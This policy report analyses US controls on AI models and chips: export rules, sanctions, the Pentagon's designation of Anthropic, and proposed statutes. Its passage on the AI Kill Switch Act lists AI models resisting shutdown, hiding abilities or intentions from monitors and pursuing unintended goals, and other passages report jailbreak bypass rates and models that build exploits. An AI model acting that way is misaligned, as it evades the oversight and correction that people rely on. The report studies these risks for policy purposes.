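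BIS will consider the data-centre applications case by case. For the most powerful chips, this looks more lenient than its policy on sales to China. The January 2026 rule on those sales allows case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, a group that includes the H200, according to Pillsbury. Stronger chips still appear to face the earlier presumption of denial. On paper, a Chinese company might have a better chance of renting Nvidia's newest chips in Thailand than of buying them.

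### Hosting a model in Malaysia

Suppose a developer in San Francisco launches a model and wants to run a copy in Malaysia so that customers there get faster answers. It can send the weights without an export licence now that entry 4E091 is gone, but it also needs a Malaysian data centre with enough chips.

If a Malaysian company owns the data centre and has to buy new chips, its supplier needs a licence. Licensing took an average of 62 days in 2025, so this would add about two months to the developer's plans, and BIS might refuse the licence.

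Using an American cloud company's data centre in the same city would avoid that wait. But the data centre could still need a licence under the worldwide requirement if the cloud company also rented 1,000 H200s there to a firm with a Chinese parent. The requirement applies to advanced chips for use in such a data centre, apparently including chips meant for other tenants, so the American developer could have to wait because of another tenant's ownership. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider serving firms with a Chinese parent from separate facilities.

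The developer could also serve Malaysian customers from data centres in Japan or Virginia. They would get the same model with slightly slower replies, so for most of them the chip rule would not delay the release. The rule would still affect customers that had to keep their data in Malaysia, as a bank might, and developers with no spare chips elsewhere.

The rule may also affect who can use the model. It covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and a Chinese-headquartered company that sends a hosted model millions of prompts a day is using the developer's chips indirectly. BIS may have meant to cover only customers who choose what the chips run. Anthropic largely avoids the question by refusing to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership. A developer without such a policy would have to work out how much computing power those customers use.

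The rule's design is also evidence in the dispute over whether using a model is an export. BIS chose to require a licence for delivering the chip to the data centre or changing its use there, which it already had the power to regulate, when it could have declared a Chinese company's remote use of the chip to be an export. Wiley's alert concludes that the rule narrows BIS's older position on cloud services but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it. That is easier to reconcile with the traditional reading than with the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic.

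Chips that stay in the United States are not exported, so a Chinese company could apparently rent them without anyone needing a licence under this rule. The Remote Access Security Act, still before the Senate when last reported, would let Commerce close this gap.

### Sanctions and their exception for information

Sanctions can apply to a hosted model whether or not its use counts as an export, because they can restrict services and payments as well as goods. Many sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then restrict foreign-exchange transactions and dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) writes and enforces the detailed rules.

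According to the Harvard Law Review, OFAC's Russia sanctions already cover some "cloud-based services", so a developer may have to refuse a sanctioned Russian customer even if export law allows the customer to use the model. A BIS export licence would not remove that restriction, because Treasury grants its own permissions.

Sanctions usually apply to particular people, companies or countries. They can keep a model from those targets indefinitely, but the developer can launch everywhere else once it can screen them out. Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, would also find it hard to repeat what Commerce did in June, because it has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

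The Berman Amendment bars the President from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", and OFAC's rules apply this exception to material that already exists. For example, a publisher can generally sell an existing novel to a reader in a sanctioned country, but the exception does not obviously let the publisher write a new one to that reader's order. The Harvard essay traces the exception to First Amendment values of free access to information.

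No court has decided how this applies to AI models. Published weights probably have the best claim to protection, because the file exists before anyone asks for it and people can copy it like a book. The government could answer that people use weights to run a machine, not to read them for the information in them. A model's answer has a weaker claim because it does not exist until a user asks for it. Continuing access to a hosted model looks most like a service.

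If a court took that view, the exception would protect open-weight models well but hosted models like Fable 5 poorly. Legion LegalTech argued for broader protection in its lawsuit, and litigants could raise that argument again if the government used IEEPA against a popular model. The argument would then be at least as important as the definition of an export.

### Foreign technology in American networks

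The Commerce Department has separate powers over foreign information and communications technology used in the United States. They come from Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American networks. The Commerce Secretary can use these powers against, for example, Chinese equipment in an American telephone network.

The Harvard Law Review finds this order a poor fit for the restrictions on Anthropic. The order is aimed at imports, and it calls for officials to determine whether particular countries or persons are foreign adversaries. It would be hard to reach that finding about a Norwegian hospital or a Canadian engineer. Because the order rests on IEEPA, the government would also have to contend with that statute's exception for informational materials.

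These powers are therefore unlikely to delay the release of an American model abroad. They could affect an American company whose product depends on a Chinese model or Chinese equipment, but they would mainly restrict the product's use in the United States.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used a power over government purchasing against Anthropic. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk on 27 February and 3 March 2026. They also ordered federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

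Hegseth made two designations under different laws, which Anthropic's brief (2026) identifies as 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts.

The California court issued a preliminary injunction against the section 3252 designation on 26 March, which the government appealed. In August the judge ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge also called the record supporting the government's actions "slim".

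The section 4713 case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend that designation while the case continued, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from performing national security work, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the litigation was continuing in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

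A district judge found one designation unlawful, but the other remains in effect. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use for Defense Department work.

The ban on contractors is narrower than the original announcements suggested. In the California case, the Justice Department said the section 3252 designation would not stop a defence contractor from using Claude for other customers. The contractor could also use an ordinary licensed copy to write software for a Pentagon system, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. But those assurances concerned section 3252, so a contractor could not safely assume they also apply to the surviving designation.

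Neither designation restricts sales to foreign customers, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June while the section 4713 designation was in force. Their effect abroad is indirect. For example, a British arms manufacturer that works for the Pentagon might have to keep Claude out of that work, and might then stop using Claude altogether because one approved AI system for the whole company is simpler than two.

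The Pentagon and Commerce also acted on nearly opposite concerns. The Pentagon worried that Anthropic would limit the American military's use of Claude, while Commerce worried that Anthropic's safeguards would not limit foreign intelligence services' use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both concerns can be reasonable, but a change that satisfies one department may not address the other's concern.

### The request about cryptography research

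Officials may also restrict AI research by asking companies to limit it. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption. The NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The Times relied on unnamed sources, who said the request was made some weeks earlier.

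In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. They had reported the findings promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

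The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Their statement mentions neither a request to pause nor a licence order. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests the companies would have disliked a long pause.

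*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

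On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), so it is uncertain what officials requested and how firmly. But the companies say that, after consulting the government, they limited who can see the findings and withheld the methods. Nobody has reported that a licence order required either step.

Export law might have let officials insist on secrecy, because an unpublished method of attack can count as technology. Under a suitable licence requirement, a laboratory could have needed permission to share the method with its own foreign researchers. But BIS had little reason to use that power on companies that were already keeping the findings secret.

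The added safeguards probably matter more to customers abroad than the secrecy does. These safeguards may change which questions a model will answer in every country, including the United States, without any decision about exports. A security researcher in Berlin could find that a new model refuses a legitimate question about encryption, and there would be no licence the researcher could apply for to get an answer.

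VandeHei also reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If this is right, the pre-release review is not voluntary in practice, and it has delayed models abroad that needed no export licence. It would also contradict the White House's statement in July that companies alone decide when to release. But VandeHei names no model or source. Until more details appear, the claim is a reason to expect hidden delays but not a good basis for estimating how common they are.

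### The American AI Exports Program

While BIS restricts some AI exports, another part of the Commerce Department promotes them through the American AI Exports Program. The program stems from an executive order that the Trump administration published alongside its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications for foreign buyers.

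In March 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) invited proposals, with a 90-day submission period starting on 1 April. A "pre-set" consortium has to cover every layer and maintain a standing offer to buyers worldwide. An "on-demand" consortium forms for a particular deal and needs only the layers that deal requires. The Commerce Secretary chooses the packages after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the President's science adviser. By 6 July, Commerce had received 78 applications but had not announced its choices, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

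Successful consortia may get help with financing, government lobbying on their behalf and priority in export licence reviews. *Promoting the Stack*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers faster licensing one of the most valuable benefits and expects the programme to appeal most to companies selling to countries where exports need a licence. It also argues that full-stack packages improve security, because American chips are much less likely to be diverted or misused if they run only American models for agreed purposes.

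The November chip rule has probably made the programme more attractive. A consortium that wants to equip a locally owned data centre in Brazil or Indonesia now needs a licence for the chips, so it would benefit from priority review. Priority does little for a developer that serves foreign customers from Virginia, because such a developer ordinarily has no application to speed up. Unless BIS gets more staff, giving some exporters priority may also mean longer waits for everyone else, including small developers outside any consortium.

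Neither the March announcement nor the July statement promises that a chosen package will be exempt from new restrictions. The June order against Anthropic was issued during the application period. A consortium offering Fable 5 could not have supplied it to any foreign buyer that month, even though Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who signed the order, also chooses the packages. A foreign government deciding whether to build its public services on an American package has reason to ask for a backup model.

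### The controls compared

The table sorts the controls by what they restrict. A conflict is a point on which two rules, courts or policies support different outcomes, and a gap is something that no standing control clearly covers.

| Restricted item | Main controls | Conflict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Is-informed letters, embargoes and end-user rules (BIS); sanctions (Treasury) | Sanctions law may protect published weights as informational materials. | BIS has no licence requirement based on training compute, and nobody can recall published weights. |
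| Access to a hosted model | Is-informed letters (BIS); sanctions on services (Treasury); requests during pre-release review | BIS's older opinions treat remote use as a service, while the June order treated it as an export. | Most foreign customers face no standing licence requirement. |
| Outputs | Export rules on controlled technology (BIS); sanctions (Treasury); developers' own safeguards | The exception for informational materials covers existing material, but a model writes its answers on request. | BIS has not said when a developer becomes the exporter of an answer. |
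| Chips | Licences by destination, customer and data-centre use (BIS) | Commerce promotes AI packages abroad while requiring chip licences for five more countries. | The November rule does not appear to cover Chinese companies renting chips inside the United States. |
| Government contracts | Supply-chain-risk designation (Defense Department) | One court struck down a designation of Anthropic and another upheld a parallel one. | The designation does not restrict sales to foreign customers. |

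## Arguments for and against licensing model releases

Most foreign customers of a hosted model face no standing licence requirement, and people disagree about whether they should. The case for requiring a licence before a powerful model reaches foreign users has four premises:

1. Some models give their users serious offensive capability.
2. Foreign access is a main route to misuse.
3. Adversaries cannot soon get the same capability elsewhere.
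4. The government can enforce the restriction at a bearable cost.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. For example, a licence requirement would achieve little if an adversary could download an equally good model next week, even if the other three premises were true.

### How dangerous the models are

The public evidence of offensive capability is mostly about cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. Anthropic shared the model with selected partners in April.

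Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had seen since it began testing. Attacks can also be cheap. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could write working exploits for about $1,000 each from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

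The main reason for caution is that test networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. When AISI described this test in July, the institute's test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

To misuse a hosted model, a customer also has to get past its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Amazon's researchers did find a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Still, the first premise is better supported for a model's weights, or for a lightly safeguarded model like Mythos 5, than for a public product like Fable 5.

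### Whether foreign access is the main risk

The US has good reason to treat foreign users differently, because its police can arrest an American who uses a model to rob a bank but not a Russian intelligence officer in Moscow. Cutting off that officer's access may be the US government's only option. Intelligence services also have the staff and money to turn a software flaw into a serious operation.

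Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Criminals in the United States would keep their access under an export licence system. Most foreign users are harmless, and some protect software that Americans also use. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding allies and foreign safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence and trust to draw on in a shared crisis.

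An export licence would not prevent some harms that involve no malicious user. A model could, for example, pursue a goal its developer never intended and do damage while an American company runs it in Virginia.

This premise therefore supports restricting foreign intelligence services and the firms that help them much more than it supports a requirement that covers every foreign person.

### How soon adversaries could catch up

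If an open-weight model can do the same thing, an adversary does not need access to the American one. How long a restriction stays useful therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same overall score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

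The gap in cybersecurity looks longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry, reports that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Measurement | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
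| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | About 3 months |

AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models in cyber capability by six to ten months through most of 2025. In July 2026 it warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would also match that spring's big jumps. By December one had done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi performs about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, nearly five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.

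For 64 days, until Moonshot published Kimi's weights, only closed models had this level of ability. That is the longest a restriction on closed models could have kept it from an adversary who was waiting for an open-weight model. Raschka's 93 days is not quite the right number for judging a licence requirement, because it grows every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

Suppose an open-weight model will match a new closed American model after six months. A two-month licence requirement would keep the capability from an adversary for up to two months, and a one-year requirement would do so for up to six. In the second half of that year, the adversary could use the open-weight model while a hospital in Norway would still need permission to use the American one.

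Six months could be valuable if defenders use it well. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that publishing a fix can help attackers before then.

A delay is therefore most useful if likely attackers have to wait and foreign defenders do not. The June order made both wait.

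The gap between American and rival models is only a rough guide to how long a restriction would delay an adversary. The delay would be shorter if the adversary stole a model's weights or built a strong model in secret. But restrictions might lengthen the gap by slowing rivals who train their models on American models' answers.

On current evidence, the third premise holds for several months after a major advance in cyber ability, but probably not for years. A licence requirement should expire or be reviewed after about that long. Imposing one on Mythos 5 now would probably achieve little, because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

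### What a restriction costs

The Commerce Department can easily enforce a crude restriction on a hosted model, as Anthropic's shutdown in June showed, but not one that depends on each user's nationality.

Some harms of the June order are well documented. It cut off staff, customers and British government testers. According to Chatham House, it also deprived the European Union of the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered days earlier, after weeks of negotiation.

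Henna Virkkunen, the EU official responsible for technological sovereignty, called the order "another wake-up call" for Europe, according to Kerry's *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026). Some diplomats had already complained to Kerry, a former acting Commerce Secretary, that Project Glasswing at first included only US participants.

It is less certain that the order will lead countries to replace American AI. Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 domestic AI projects, but governments had many reasons to start them, so the number does not measure the order's effect.

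Kerry's prediction is based partly on what happened after Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance in 2013. President Obama assured Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Some foreign customers looked for alternatives to American technology, and the EU's highest court later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry was in office at the time and thinks the June order similarly treated allies as adversaries.

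The comparison is useful but imperfect. The surveillance was secret and had gone on for years, whereas the June order was public within hours and ended after 18 days. But foreign customers did learn that a service they depend on can disappear on a Friday evening. Those who want a model that no American official can switch off may choose an open-weight one, and the best of these are Chinese. That would undermine the administration's goal of spreading American AI.

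The effect on recruitment is also a prediction. A German researcher might hesitate to join an American laboratory if an order could cut them off from the model they were hired to study. This concern seems reasonable, but there appear to be no public figures on rejected job offers or resignations after the June order.

If Anthropic is right that the bypass was minor, the fourth premise is therefore false for a sudden worldwide restriction like the one in June. It is more plausible for a short restriction that exempts the developer's own staff and known defenders from the start.

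### Letters, temporary classifications and voluntary review

Officials can impose a justified restriction in several ways. An is-informed letter is the fastest, but nobody else knows what standard the government applied. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, calls the June order a "blunt trade instrument" with no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and ordering a shutdown.

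Letters also leave room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. There is no public evidence that this happened in June, but without published reasons, outsiders would struggle to tell a security decision from a political one.

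The temporary classification that Mayer Brown suggested, 0Y521, would be more open. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs the agreement of the Defense and State departments to use it. The classification normally lasts a year, though BIS can extend it. In January 2020, BIS used it for certain software for training neural networks on satellite imagery, requiring a licence to send the software to any country except Canada.

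The same rule would apply to every developer whose model fitted the published description. Officials could still write a description that fitted only one company's product, but everyone could see that they had. The approach would work best for model weights, because it would not settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

Voluntary review lets officials find a problem before anyone depends on the model, but on its own it gives them no power to stop a developer that disagrees.

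People outside the agencies can also influence informal review. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites reports that David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, helped persuade President Trump to hold off on an earlier version of the order. It adds that developers can appeal directly to Trump, and that some have donated to him or his projects.

### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

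Congress could instead pass a law that sets out when the government may restrict a model. House members from both parties introduced two such bills on 23 July 2026.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, undergo annual independent audits and release a report before deploying a new model, according to BillTrack50's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Licensed outside organisations would also continually assess the very largest developers. The bill is a stand-alone version of part of the broader Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

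The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. BillTrack50 summarises this threshold as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage, for example through a cyberattack carried out without human oversight. According to PolicyRisk, provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, and final orders would generally last up to 90 days but could be renewed. Wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

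An order under the FRONTIER Act could cover development and use inside the company, so officials could restrict a model without calling the restriction an export control. But they would have to show a much greater danger than Commerce publicly showed in June. They might have been able to do so if Fable 5 was a potential cyber weapon, as Sacks described it, but not if the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, as Anthropic said.

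The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, deals with models that escape their developers' control. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as a way to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is narrower, because the Secretary of Homeland Security must first determine that an incident has occurred.

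The bill covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing power, if the company that offers them earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Those companies would have to be able to cut off a user, stop the model from running or shut it down entirely. Any of these events, outside testing, would count as an incident:

- The model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
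- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring system.
- It pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

The last two are broad enough to cover fairly minor misbehaviour, so officials would have considerable discretion, though the bill requires their response to be proportionate. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and a request not answered within five days would count as refused. It could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The order would stay in force during the reconsideration, and ignoring it could cost the company $20 million a day.

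The bill would probably not have authorised the June order. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass by testing the model, and the bill excludes structured testing in a controlled environment. The bill also does little about open-weight models, because a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

Homeland Security would act through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center. The FRONTIER Act would leave emergency decisions with the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June letters. The Brennan Center would prefer Congress to create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and potentially license them.

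### Comparing the four designs

| Design | Speed | Predictability | Room for favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Hours | Low, because there is no public test | High, since it can target one company in private |
| Temporary classification (0Y521) | Probably days or weeks | Moderate, because developers can read the description | Moderate, since one rule applies to all developers |
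| Statute with tests and court review | Slow to pass, but orders could then be quick | High if the tests are clear | Lower, though officials still judge the risk |
| Voluntary review alone | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Low while the framework is secret | High, since officials can make informal requests |

A statute looks like the best of these options if it includes a fast emergency power. Developers would know from its tests what to expect, and a court could check whether officials had met them. Until Congress passes one, a temporary classification seems better than a letter for restricting a whole model. Letters make more sense for their traditional purpose of restricting exports to a particular customer that officials learn is dangerous.

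A new statute might change little if officials could still send a letter instead. The AI Kill Switch Act does not amend the export control laws. The Center for American Progress's proposal would deal with this problem by applying disclosure and court review whichever power officials use.

### Where Anthropic, the administration and Congress stand

Anthropic objected to the June order but wants stronger government powers over AI. The company, led by Dario Amodei, supports mandatory testing, a government power to block high-risk models and a threshold of 10^25 training operations. In June 2026 it also repeated its calls for a global pause in AI development, according to Chatham House. These positions are consistent with its objection to the order, which was more about the evidence and process than the government's right to intervene.

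The administration officially opposes mandatory licensing. According to the Brennan Center, Trump rejected a 90-day review period because he thought it would stifle innovation. In practice, the administration has kept the power to restrict a model quickly without committing to a public standard for when it will do so.

Neither bill seems close to passing. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce his own shutdown bill on 16 September, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). Amodei had said a few days earlier that the industry must slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Senators from both parties still expected no legislation to advance. "We never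 do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat.

In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for a law that would include federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). If Congress has not passed the two House bills by early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.
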